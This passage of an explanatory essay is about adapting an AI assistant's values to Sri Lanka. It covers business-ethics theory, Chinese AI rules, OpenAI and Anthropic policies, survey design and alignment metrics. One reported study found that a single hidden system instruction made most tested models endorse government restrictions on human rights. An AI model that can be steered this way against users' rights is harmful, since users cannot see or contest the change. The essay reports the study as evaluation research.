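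Donaldson and Dunfee thought such cases "relatively easy". Scherer disagrees, citing their treatment of Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving, which was still in force at the time. Donaldson and Dunfee preferred international standards of equal treatment to Saudi law without clearly justifying the preference. They also declined to treat honesty as a hypernorm in the case of market researchers who hide which firm hired them, although religions, philosophers and legal systems widely require people to tell the truth.

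Scherer's deeper objection is that powerful groups have shaped the religions, industry standards and international institutions used as evidence, so agreement among them may only reflect who won earlier struggles. Scherer turns instead to discourse ethics, associated with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which holds that a norm is justified if the people it affects could accept it in open discussion without coercion.

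In *Donaldsonian Themes* (2016), Donaldson conceded that the original theory had neglected such discussion. *The enduring potential of justified hypernorms* (2019) proposed a compromise. A company would commit to norms that had come out of real discussion, treat them as outer limits, and work out local norms within them by talking to the people concerned. Staying within the limits would not prove that a local practice was right.

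On a more modest reading of the theory, each community has its own most general norms, and a hypernorm is a point where these converge. This reading is easier to defend because it needs no principles above all communities, so nobody has to speak for humanity. But it strengthens Mayer and Cava's objection, because if communities haven't converged on equality for women, no hypernorm protects the women who most need one.

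The human-rights treaties a host country has joined are probably the most defensible limits on which local values a company should follow there. Sri Lanka, for example, joined the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1980, the one on discrimination against women in 1981 and the one on children in 1991. Joining a treaty doesn't prove popular consent, since governments make that decision and their people may not agree. But the treaties still have advantages over a list drawn up at a company's head office: many states negotiated them over years, local campaigners can and do appeal to them, and they explicitly prohibit sex discrimination.

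### Agreeing on conduct for different reasons

Some critics think human rights assume a Western picture of people as separate individuals. Ubuntu, a tradition in southern African thought, holds that a person becomes a person through other persons. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has developed it into a moral theory in which right actions honour relationships where people share a way of life and care about one another's good. If a woman asked whether to leave work to look after a parent, an adviser who thought this way would first consider how each choice would affect her family, and only later what she is free to do.

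Elders still may not do as they like. If one member of a family serves and the others only command, the others aren't caring for her good, so the arrangement is wrong under the theory even without an appeal to individual autonomy. A Buddhist might condemn it because it causes suffering, and a Catholic because it offends human dignity.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in the 1990s that people could agree on human rights, each from within their own tradition, and gave the example of reformist Buddhists in Thailand. Developers can use this idea because they need people to agree on what an assistant does, but not on the reasons for it. For example, a Buddhist monk and a secular lawyer can both insist that an assistant must not help a family lock a daughter in the house.

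Agreement on general words is much less useful than agreement on specific answers. Nearly everyone in Sri Lanka would say that a dying woman deserves dignity, but they would disagree about whether dignity requires telling her she is dying. A company that consults local people should therefore show them specific answers to specific questions.

### Governments, peoples and minorities

Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, warned in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) that people with bad intentions could use culture to justify abuses, for example by claiming that the local culture doesn't value privacy or that it approves of state intervention. People who make such claims often don't lose any privacy themselves.

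China's rules show how a government can write its own interests into a statement of national values. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list that includes harmony, equality, patriotism and the rule of law. The measures ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that harms the country's image. They also ban content that promotes ethnic hatred and require companies to prevent discrimination.

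Many Chinese people would support the last two rules, and some would support all of them. We can't tell from the rules how many, because people who reject the political ones can't safely campaign against them. For that reason, the rules fail Donaldson and Dunfee's test of authenticity, regardless of how a free vote would turn out. The rules are even less informative about what Uyghurs or Tibetans support. A company that operates in China has to obey the rules or leave, but it should say that the law requires it to remove what it removes. It shouldn't call the result "Chinese values" or give the same answers to Chinese speakers in Malaysia.

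Democracies need the same care. Sri Lanka's constitution gives Buddhism "the foremost place", and about 70% of the population is Buddhist. An assistant that took this as the country's values would serve Hindu, Muslim and Christian households badly, along with Buddhists who want a secular state. (The next section covers ways of finding out how far people within a country disagree.)

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

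OpenAI's localization policy of February 2026 specifies what a local version may and may not change. Some limits apply to every use of its models, including in products that other companies build. OpenAI says it won't let its models be used for persecution, terrorism or mass surveillance, or to manipulate people, exclude groups or erode participation in civic life.

For its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also promises not to change the balance of facts and to disclose anything the law requires it to omit. Each affected answer must state what kind of information is missing and why, and ChatGPT must mark anything added. Users should have easy access to safety-critical information.

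These promises cover facts much better than values. An answer about caring for a parent can keep every fact and still push the daughter towards resigning, through its tone and what it mentions first. The policy has no test for that and doesn't specify who decides whether the balance of facts has changed. A notice about omissions is still valuable because it lets readers tell a government's wishes from the model's ordinary answer.

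Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, relies more on the model's judgment. Where feasible, Claude should act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, and it should be wary of reducing the world's diversity. On contested political questions, it should normally give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself, but it should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. A few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons of mass destruction, apply regardless of what a deployer or user wants.

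The constitution's standard works well for questions that nobody foresaw. But Claude has to estimate what a Tamil grandmother could reasonably accept, and she takes no part in the estimate. Scherer objects to hypernorms that philosophers derive on their own, and that objection applies here too.

### When models accept limits on rights

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how firmly eleven models from American, Chinese and French developers support human rights. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote 144 scenarios in which an unnamed government restricts one of 24 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The scenarios include a mild and a severe restriction of each right in normal times, during civil unrest and during a natural disaster. In one, officials make hurricane survivors in a shelter wear wristbands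 that track their movements.

The researchers machine-translated the scenarios from English into seven other languages, making 1,152 scenarios in all. The models wrote a paragraph about each, and GPT-4.1 scored the paragraphs from 1 (strongly rejecting the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorsing it).

Most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. In a second set of scenarios, based on the European Convention on Human Rights, the eleven models averaged 2.85 in English and 3.39 in Chinese. All the models also accepted restrictions on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than on civil and political ones, and most accepted more restrictions after natural disasters than during unrest.

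A high score isn't always a fault, since human-rights law permits some restrictions in emergencies. The differences between languages are harder to excuse. The scenarios name no country, so a Hindi speaker and an English speaker are asking about the same government and hurricane. Nobody could defend the gap as respect for Indian values, because nothing in the study shows that Hindi speakers want weaker rights. Machine translation may explain part of the differences, but most of the meaning survived when the researchers translated the scenarios back into English. Less survived from Zulu than from the other languages.

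Instructions had a larger effect than language. Samway and colleagues told the models to act as staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average scores for the two roles differed by 3.10 points on a scale that spans four points. Google's Gemma 3 27B had the second-lowest score of all without instructions, 2.27, but scored almost 5 as a defender of authority. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 2.4 in that role. A deployer that wanted to please a government ministry could have removed most of these models' caution by adding one sentence that users never see.

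The results also depended on how the researchers asked. When the models only picked a number, none differed significantly from the human raters, but when they wrote paragraphs, nine of the eleven did, usually by accepting more restrictions. The human comparison is weak because it rests on four computer-science students who rated 20 scenarios and whose average ratings ranged from 2.10 to 3.60.

The tests took place between June and October 2025, and developers have since replaced most of these models. The study also did not cover Sinhala or Tamil. The company in the Sri Lankan case would have to repeat it in both languages, with its own system instructions and written answers.

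### Six requests to the Sri Lankan assistant

When answering requests, the company should follow local convention where it settles the question and following it leaves nobody worse off. It should present several views where Sri Lankans reasonably disagree, and refuse where its help would contribute to serious harm or violate someone's rights. Many requests need more than one of these responses.

When a man asks for help writing to an older neighbour for a small loan, the assistant should fully follow local customs of address. Sinhala has several words for "you", but speakers often avoid them all by using a title or a family term such as *akka* (elder sister). Tamil has a familiar *nī* and a respectful *nīṅkaḷ*. Addressing the neighbour like a schoolfriend would embarrass the man, and no principle requires the assistant to do so. If he prefers the plainer form, the assistant can use it.

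The woman who may leave her job to care for a parent needs an answer that treats her family as part of the decision and then offers several views of what she should do. Under Sri Lanka's Protection of the Rights of Elders Act of 2000, children must not neglect their parents, and parents who can't support themselves can claim maintenance, but the Act doesn't require a daughter to resign. The assistant should ask what the parent wants and who else could help, and it should mention brothers as readily as sisters. If it assumed that daughters do the caring, it would be taking one side of an argument among Sri Lankan families.

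The assistant should again set out more than one view when a daughter asks whether to tell her gravely ill mother the diagnosis. Some families believe that the news destroys hope and that children should carry the burden. Others believe that a dying person should know, so that she can settle her affairs, make peace with relatives or prepare for death as her religion teaches. The assistant should also ask whether the mother has ever said how much she wants to know. It can help the daughter think about waiting, but it should refuse to forge a test result. It also must not lie if the mother herself asks it what her medicine is for, because she needs the truth to make decisions about her own treatment.

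Suppose a Muslim father in Sri Lanka asks an AI assistant to help arrange his 15-year-old daughter's marriage. The assistant should refuse, even if the marriage would be legal. Sri Lanka's general marriage law sets the minimum age at 18, but the Muslim Marriage and Divorce Act of 1951 sets no such minimum, and Parliament had not changed this by the end of 2025. Muslim women in Sri Lanka have campaigned for years to raise the age. Two Muslims marrying each other can't choose the general law instead, so the Act fails Donaldson and Dunfee's condition that people be free to leave. The girl has had no say, and child marriage has no legal effect under the treaty on discrimination against women. The assistant should explain its refusal without suggesting that Islam requires such marriages, and tell the father where to find advice on child protection.

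A young man writes in Tamil that he loves another man, and asks whether this is wrong and whether to tell his parents. The assistant first needs to get the law right. Sections 365 and 365A of Sri Lanka's Penal Code, which date from British rule, criminalise same-sex acts. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that a bill to repeal this part of the law would be constitutional, but the sections were still in force at the end of 2025. The company should check their status again before launch and continue to do so afterwards.

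He also needs a warning that relatives who share his phone may read the conversation. On the moral question, the assistant can explain that religious teachers and families disagree. It should not present the claim that he is ill as another view, because the claim is false. The World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its list of diseases in 1990. The assistant shouldn't press him to come out, as an American advice column might, since he could lose his home. If his parents ask how to cure him or report him to the police, it should refuse to help. Obeying a country's law doesn't oblige a company to help parents use it against their son.

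The last request comes from a student, who asks who was to blame for the civilian deaths at the end of the civil war in 2009. The assistant must give the same facts in Sinhala, Tamil and English. A UN panel reported in 2011 that there were credible allegations that government forces had shelled hospitals and that the Tamil Tigers, the separatist army, had used civilians as human shields. The panel thought as many as 40,000 civilians might have died, a figure the government disputed. The assistant should then describe how people remember these events. Many Sinhalese mainly remember the end of decades of bombings. Many Tamils mourn relatives who died or disappeared, and some call the killing genocide, which Sri Lankan governments have denied.

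If the student went on to ask for a post calling all Tamils or all Muslims terrorists, the assistant should refuse. Posts of this kind spread on Facebook before and during the anti-Muslim riots near Kandy in 2018. Sri Lankan law forbids incitement to ethnic or religious hatred, but the company can't let the police decide what the assistant refuses. In 2019 they used that law to arrest the writer Shakthika Sathkumara over a short story about Buddhist monks, and the assistant should be willing to discuss that story.

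## Finding out what local people value

Before an assistant can fairly describe Sri Lankan views on whether to tell a dying woman her diagnosis, somebody has to find out what those views are and roughly how many people hold each. The company has to decide whom to ask, which situations to ask about, what form the questions should take and how to combine the answers. A bad decision on any of these can lead it to describe a country confidently but in a way that many people there wouldn't recognise.

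Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tested these decisions by building Re3Culture, a data set from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants first filled in two standard questionnaires about values. They then answered real-life questions on topics such as family, work and religion, producing 6,402 records. For each question, participants chose the relevant values from a short list, ranked them, wrote the answer they would recommend and described answers they would find inappropriate. They did this twice, once for their own views and once for what they thought their community expected.

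### Whom to ask

The app's users are easy to reach, but old, ill or poor people are less likely than their children to use it. The company needs to hear from the whole host community, including patients who never use the app.

If a developer picks survey respondents at random, it can work out how far chance may have distorted the result. For a yes-or-no question, the 95% margin of error is at most 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of people who answered. With 205 people, that is about 6.8 percentage points. If 55% of them answer yes, the true figure for the country probably lies between 48% and 62%.

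About three-quarters of Sri Lankans are Sinhalese, about 15% are Tamils and about 10% are Muslims, whom official statistics treat as an ethnic group. A random sample of 205 people would therefore include roughly 154 Sinhalese, 31 Tamils and 20 Muslims. The margin of error for 20 people is about 22 points, so if 55% of the Muslims in the sample would tell the mother, the true figure could be anywhere from 33% to 77%. The 31 Tamils would also come from two communities, one whose families have lived in the north and east for centuries and one descended from Indians who came to work on the plantations under British rule.

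The usual remedy is to interview more people from small groups than their share of the population would warrant. Suppose the company can afford 600 interviews. A proportional sample would include about 60 Muslims, with a margin of error of nearly 13 points. If the company instead interviews 200 people from each of the three groups, the margin for each is about 7 points. To estimate the national figure, it must then weight each group's answers by the group's share of the population, and the national margin rises from 4.0 points to about 5.3. This small loss of national precision is worth accepting because it lets the company draw useful conclusions about Tamils and Muslims.

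The margin-of-error formula doesn't work for people who volunteer online. It accounts only for chance variation in random samples, and volunteers select themselves, perhaps because they are young, urban or already interested in the subject. Recruiting ten thousand volunteers wouldn't help if they were still mostly young and urban. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026), a Sri Lankan project that a later section covers, nevertheless reported margins of error for 205 online volunteers, including 162 Sinhalese and three Burghers (descendants of European settlers). It also used a confidence level of 85%, which gives margins about a quarter narrower than the usual 95%.

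Asking a wide range of people matters because people within one culture can differ almost as much as people in different ones. On one of the standard questionnaires, with a six-point scale, Yao and colleagues found that demographic groups within a culture, such as the young and the old, differed by an average of 0.306 points, while cultures differed by 0.354. Some of the gap within cultures may be due to chance, because averages from small groups vary more than averages from large ones. The four cultures are also near neighbours, so adding Brazil or Nigeria might have widened the gap between cultures. Even so, a company that asked only young people in Colombo could learn very little about what their parents value.

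Re3Culture's sample also has gaps. Local data-labelling companies recruited the participants, who had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, so people like the sick mother were probably rare. The researchers sought a variety of ages, regions and ethnic groups but don't claim to have matched any national population. The number of participants is unclear, because the researchers advertise "700+" but their tables list 924, including 342 in Singapore. No participants represented a South Asian country, so the Sri Lankan company can use the study's method but not its answers.

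### Personal views and perceived expectations

What people think is right can differ from what they think others expect of them. Re3Culture participants' own values were similar, but not identical, to the values they attributed to their community. Most earlier data sets don't record whether people answered based on their own values or on what they thought others expected.

The difference between what people want and what they think others expect matters because people can misjudge one another. Suppose most Sri Lankans would want to know if they were dying, but each believes that other families prefer silence. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A survey about expectations would wrongly suggest that the country favours silence, and an assistant that followed the survey would help reinforce the mistake. Perceived expectations can also lag behind changes in what people want,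 and they tend to leave out less visible groups.

A company needs to know both what people expect and what they want for themselves. If the daughter asks how her aunts will react when she tells her mother the truth, she needs to know what people expect. When the company decides which option its assistant should mention first, it should give more weight to what people want for themselves, and above all to what patients want.

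### Simulated respondents

Surveys are expensive, so some researchers have language models answer them as if they were members of a culture. Yao and colleagues tried this with American and Chinese models, with models built for Japan, Korea and South-East Asia, and with versions of a Qwen model they had fine-tuned on cultural data. In some tests they gave the model only the name of a culture, and in others they added a real participant's demographic details.

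Both kinds of instruction brought the models closer to the human answers on one standard questionnaire but didn't consistently help with open-ended questions. Random portions of the human sample still came closer than the models did, though that comparison is slightly unfair because part of a sample is bound to resemble the whole. The pattern of the models' errors is a better reason for caution. Simulated people varied less than real ones, and in nearly every culture they matched perceived expectations better than personal views. They also tended to match adults under 45 better than older people. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Malay and Indian residents better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

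If the same errors appeared in Sri Lanka, the simulated answers would reflect the country's reputation rather than its people's opinions, and would underrepresent older people and small minorities. Simulated respondents might still help the company spot confusing questions before a survey begins, but the survey's answers should come from real people.

### Which situations to ask about

The best-known questionnaires are about life in general. The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, sends interviewers to people's homes. Its Indonesian team, WVS Indonesia, says the samples must represent at least 95% of a country's population. The fifth round had a minimum of 1,200 interviews in most countries, according to the catalogue of IHSN, an international network for household surveys. A random sample of that size gives national results a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The eighth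 round began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page.

In the seventh round, interviewers asked whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. The share who said yes would help the Sri Lankan company, but it wouldn't settle whether the woman who may leave her job, her brother or a paid carer should provide the care.

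The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory covers ten basic values, including security, conformity, benevolence (caring for people close to you) and self-direction (making your own choices). A short version of his questionnaire measures them with 21 items. Researchers average a person's ratings for each value, then subtract that person's average across all ten. Suppose a woman scores 4.5 for benevolence and 3.5 for self-direction, with an overall average of 4.0. Her final scores are +0.5 and −0.5. A man who scores 3.0 and 2.0, with an overall average of 2.5, gets the same final scores. The subtraction corrects for people who rate everything highly, but it also means the scores can't show whether she values benevolence more than he does.

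The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's questionnaire is mainly a tool for comparing countries. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), people imagine an ideal job and rate its features from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). Other items go beyond work. Researchers then combine the average ratings into six scores. For individualism, the calculation is:

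35 × (job security − time for home life) + 35 × (a job that family and friends respect − interesting work)

If the average ratings are 1.9 for security, 1.5 for home life, 2.6 for respect and 1.8 for interesting work, the result is 14 + 28 = 42. That number is meaningful only in comparison with another country's. The official rules for Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module* therefore require matched samples from two or more societies, meaning people who are alike in most respects except nationality. The rules prohibit using the survey to compare individuals or to study one country alone, so the company couldn't give it only to 600 Sri Lankans.

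Many people use published country scores instead. The Culture Factor Group, a consultancy that publishes the scores, traces them on its *Frequently asked questions* page to studies Hofstede carried out between 1967 and 1973, but says researchers have since added and updated dimensions. Eriksson and Gerlach (2021) point out that the country data come from the original questionnaire, not its revised versions. A company that takes a score from a website therefore can't assume the current questionnaire would give the same result.

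General values are a poor guide to particular decisions. Yao and colleagues compared each participant's scores on the Schwartz questionnaire with how that person ranked values in concrete situations. The scores correctly predicted which of two values a person ranked higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method of comparison may explain some of this weakness, because GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, had to assign each value that participants chose to one of Schwartz's ten.

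But people's priorities also changed with the subject. On law, rights and social justice, conformity received about 20% of the total weight and self-direction 15%. On personal life choices, conformity received 12% and self-direction 36%. If a company learned only that Sri Lankans value conformity, its product could give bad advice to a daughter choosing between her job and her parent.

Someone also has to choose which situations to ask people about. Yao and colleagues gathered questions from real chatbot conversations and earlier data sets, then used language models to filter them. Participants could answer a question only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 for cultural importance, distinctiveness and realism. Family, education, work and personal life choices were among the most popular subjects in all four countries. Singaporeans chose religion and politics about 2 percentage points more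 often than the four-country average.

Participants had a real say, but only over the questions that passed the filter. One step kept a question only if models playing members of different cultures answered it differently, so a conflict that didn't show up in the models' answers could be removed before any participant saw it. The Sri Lankan company would do better to start by asking people which decisions they find hard.

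### What form the questions should take

Developers already collect people's choices between two answers for preference training. Yao and colleagues checked how much such choices reveal about values, using PRISM, an older collection in which 1,500 people talked to language models and rated the replies. They took 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects and used GPT-5.4 to sort the reasons in people's written comments, each of which could mention several. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the person's values, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness, 29.5% for factual quality and 17.4% for good writing. Even for the pairs of answers that differed most in their values, only 10.4% of comments mentioned such agreement.

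Some people may call an answer helpful because it suits their values, so 11.4% could be too low. Still, a company that collected thousands of these choices in Sri Lanka might mostly learn which answers were useful and well written.

Asking people only for a verdict also hides their reasons. One Re3Culture participant in Singapore and one in China both thought media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant in Singapore cared about accuracy, while the one in China cared about public safety and order. They might well disagree about an accurate report that could cause a panic.

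Re3Culture participants ranked their values before writing an answer. A language model judged that 95.3% of the written answers fitted the rankings. When the researchers swapped each person's top two values, 84.5% still fitted. The order therefore carried some information, but less than a reader might conclude from the 95.3% alone.

The wording of questions also affects the answers. In a Sri Lankan pilot, Muthugala and colleagues found that many people rated "political freedom" as unimportant when asked about it by name, but supported it more strongly when the question described a situation.

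Interviews can uncover values that nobody thought to list. Re3Culture took its lists from the answers of language models, many of them answering as members of particular cultures, although participants could add their own values. An interviewer can ask a woman who nursed her mother what happened, who decided what to say and what she would do differently. She might explain that a patient who knows she is dying can arrange an almsgiving to Buddhist monks in her own name. The interviewer's identity also matters, since a Tamil widow in the north may not speak frankly to a Sinhala-speaking stranger from Colombo.

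In a deliberation, ordinary residents work through a question together. Organisers choose people by lot so that the group roughly matches the population, invite speakers who disagree to brief them, and hold small-group discussions before a vote. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members and a chair, spent five weekends on abortion before it voted in 2017. A Sri Lankan assembly would need interpreters, and might need separate meetings for younger women, who might not contradict older people. A later section discusses who sets the agenda and whether a company has to follow the result.

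| Method | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Free to download, but only for countries it has reached; a new national round needs a large field team | Particular decisions, and changes since the last round |
| Schwartz's questionnaire | A few minutes per person | How people rank values in a given situation |
| Hofstede's questionnaire | A few minutes per person, but in at least two countries | Differences between individuals, and most family decisions |
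| Situated questions, as in Re3Culture | $15 to $28.50 per participant-hour, including recruitment and management | Situations that nobody put on the list |
| Interviews | An hour or more of a skilled interviewer's time per person, then transcription and translation | How common each view is |
| Deliberation | Several days of many people's time, plus facilitators, interpreters and travel | What people think if they haven't heard the arguments |

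At Re3Culture's rates, paying 600 people for two hours each would cost between $18,000 and $34,000. Many companies could afford that, though reaching people without internet access would cost more. A sensible plan would start with about thirty interviews to find the situations that matter, then ask a large random sample about them. The company could use deliberation only for the one or two questions that divide people most.

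### What people want from AI products

A company can also ask people directly how AI should treat their culture. The Google study *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,629 adults in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. Respondents first described in their own words what "culture" meant to them, so that the researchers' categories wouldn't influence them. They then chose the three most important parts of their cultural identity from a list of 19, rated how sensitive each would be for AI to depict, and said whether anything should never appear in AI tools.

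Religion or tradition was chosen most often overall (48%), followed by family (39%), nationality (36%) and ethnicity or tribe (34%). Answers varied widely by country, with ethnicity or tribe chosen by only 12% of Italians but 74% of Indonesians. Some subjects were important to few people, but most of those people also considered them sensitive. For example, only 4% considered caste important, but about 65% of that group also considered it sensitive.

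The share of respondents who thought that AI should never represent some aspects of their culture ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon. Their examples included prayers, sacred objects, massacres and slavery. Respondents saw inaccurate information as the main threat to how AI represents culture, whether or not they knew the technology well.

van Liemt and colleagues suggest that models could refuse more readily in some regions, depending on what people there find sensitive. Their own figures show the difficulty with this. In India, 39% wanted some subjects off limits and 39% didn't, with most of the rest unsure. A refusal that applied to the whole country would satisfy some Indians by withholding information from others. For most sensitive subjects, it would be better to take more care over accuracy and let users choose how much they want to see.

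The researchers call their sample nationally representative, but the survey ran online, reached only 56 people in Cameroon and used only English in India and Nigeria. Their table of ages shows nobody over 34 in Nigeria. The questions also concern how AI depicts a culture more than how it advises people. The company could learn from a Sri Lankan version to take care with Buddhist images, but not what to say to a dying woman's daughter.

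### How to combine the answers

Suppose the company asks a random sample of 205 Sri Lankans whether a family should keep a terminal diagnosis from the patient. The following results are invented and are not evidence of what these groups think.

| Group | Keep it from her | Tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Sinhalese (154) | 92 | 62 |
| Tamils (31) | 8 | 23 |
| Muslims (20) | 4 | 16 |
| Everyone (205) | 104 | 101 |

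If the company treats anything that more than half of the sample agrees with as a national value, it will list silence as the Sri Lankan value by a margin of three people. The list would not show that about three-quarters of the Tamils and four-fifths of the Muslims disagree. With a margin of error of 6.8 points, a second sample could easily reverse the result.

A larger sample would fix the uncertainty but not the unfairness. A value needs 103 votes to pass in this sample, so it passes if two-thirds of the Sinhalese hold it, even if every Tamil and every Muslim rejects it. A value that every Tamil and every Muslim holds still fails unless about a third of the Sinhalese share it. Muthugala and colleagues, who used a more-than-half rule, acknowledge that the rule can exclude values that matter a great deal to fewer people. A two-thirds threshold would exclude even more of them.

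Averages can mislead by hiding disagreement. If half the respondents rate secrecy 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3, a rating nobody chose.

The alternative is to keep the full spread of answers and who gave them. Yao and colleagues define cultural value alignment as a match, across many situations, between a model's answers and the range of judgments in a community, including how common each judgment is. From the invented results, the company would learn that the country is almost evenly divided and that the assistant should present both views. It would also learn not to use a family's ethnicity to guess what the family wants. Eight of the 31 Tamils favour silence, so an assistant that assumed Tamils want openness would be wrong about a quarter of them.

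A company that knows the full range of local views still has to decide how its product will handle them. An answer can present two views, but one has to come first, and a memory feature can have only one default setting. Giving every view equal space can also make a rare opinion look common, so the company has to record how many people hold each view. It should refuse to act on some views however many people hold them, for the reasons that apply to child marriage.

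Detailed records can also expose people in small groups. If a sample includes only three Burghers, a file that lists each person's age, district, religion and opinions could identify them to their neighbours. The company should keep such files private and publish separate results only for groups large enough that nobody can pick out one person's answers.

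## Measuring how far a model's values differ from local ones

Once the company knows how Sri Lankans answer a question, it can ask its assistant the same question and compare the answers. The questions usually come from an existing survey, such as the World Values Survey. The tester asks the model each question many times, because a model picks its words partly at random and may answer differently each time. For each question, the tester uses a formula to calculate a single number for the difference between how often the model picks each option and how often people in the country do. The average of these numbers is the model's score for that country.

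This procedure treats each run of the model as one respondent, which is a loose comparison. People answer differently because they hold different views, but a model's answers to the same question vary by chance. The tester controls how much they vary with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, most models give nearly the same answer every time, so a model that seemed to hold mixed views at a higher temperature will seem to hold only one.

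### Comparing two spreads of answers

One formula for the comparison is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let pᵢ be the share of people who choose option i, qᵢ the share of the model's answers that choose it, and mᵢ the value halfway between them. Then:

divergence = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is in bits and lies between 0 and 1. If an answer is equally likely to come from the population or the model, the divergence measures how much information it provides, on average, about its source. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions of answers are identical, so an answer provides no information about its source, and 1 when they have no option in common, so any answer is enough to identify its source.

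Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used the divergence in this form. Other researchers take its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which also runs from 0 to 1 but is larger than the divergence everywhere between those endpoints. The abbreviation JSD can mean either one, and *CultureBank* (2024), for example, uses it for the distance.

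Suppose a survey in one Sri Lankan district asks when a family should tell a patient that she is dying, and the company asks two models the same question. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Tell her at once | Only if she asks | Never | Divergence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| Model A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.24 | 0.49 |

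For Model A, the halfway values are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The population's sum is 0.6 × log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.4) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.3) = 0.3510 + 0 − 0.1585 = 0.1925. The same calculation with the model's shares gives 0.1685, and the average of the two is about 0.18. For Model B, the halfway values are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The two sums are 0.1510 and 0.3219, and their average is about 0.24.

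Model B always gives the answer that most people favour, but it scores worse because it never gives the answers that the other 40% prefer. Model A scores better because it gives all three answers, even though half the time it recommends silence, which nine in ten people reject. A company that chose between the models on this score alone would pick the one whose advice more people would object to.

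Other measures reverse the ranking. If the options count as 1, 2 and 3, the population's average is 1.5, Model A's is 2.3 and Model B's is 1.0, so Model B is closer. Model B also ranks higher if the only criterion is whether a model's most frequent answer matches the population's. The Jensen-Shannon formula ignores the order of the options, so if everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement, a model that always mildly agrees and one that always strongly disagrees both score 1, the worst possible result.

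The right measure depends on the product. A tool that describes public opinion, or stands in for survey respondents, has to match the full spread of local answers. When the company must choose one setting for everybody, such as a polite form of address, the most popular answer is a better target.

The daughter who asks whether to tell her mother the diagnosis would be better served by a single answer that presents all three views. An assistant that matched the population perfectly would instead tell one daughter in ten, at random, never to reveal it, whatever she had said about her mother. A multiple-choice test can't give credit for presenting all three views, because the model has to pick one option.

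### GlobalOpinionQA

Many later tests use GlobalOpinionQA, a data set that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. About 1,000 people in each country took part in the Pew surveys, according to *SimBench* (2025).

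Durmus and colleagues used the distance rather than the divergence, and subtracted it from 1 so that a higher score means a closer match. On their scale, Model A would score 0.58 and Model B 0.51. They also read the probability that the model assigned to each option instead of asking each question repeatedly. This is quicker but requires access that a deployer may not have.

One study tested a single model from Anthropic, which had learned mostly from English text. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers closest to those of people who speak those languages.

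The model was also far more certain than any population. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Asking how someone from Russia would answer could replace this certainty with a stereotype. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, but the model put it at 74%. (The next section covers whether such instructions help.)

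That model is now outdated, but researchers still use the data set, often in ways that make their scores impossible to compare. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) warns that its scores don't match other studies' because it selects different questions and constructs the model's answers differently. In one test it also left out every World Values Survey question, because its simulated respondents drew on that survey and might have repeated it. Without these details, a buyer can learn very little from a vendor's claim of "0.75 on GlobalOpinionQA".

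A model can score well for a country by chance. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave similar answers for every country, near the middle of almost every scale. If a country's people also happen to be near the middle, a model will seem to represent them well even if it has learned nothing about them. A tester should therefore check whether the model matches Sri Lankans any better than a worldwide average would.

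### How much the format matters

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind these scores: that a model's apparent values stay the same when the format changes, that its agreement with a culture on some subjects predicts agreement on others, and that instructions can make it answer like people from a given country. The tests used five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral.

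Researchers tested the effect of format using 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked the model to reply with an option's full text instead of its number, neither of which changes what the question means. The standard deviation between countries (a measure of how far apart they were) was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that. Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model seemed to resemble.

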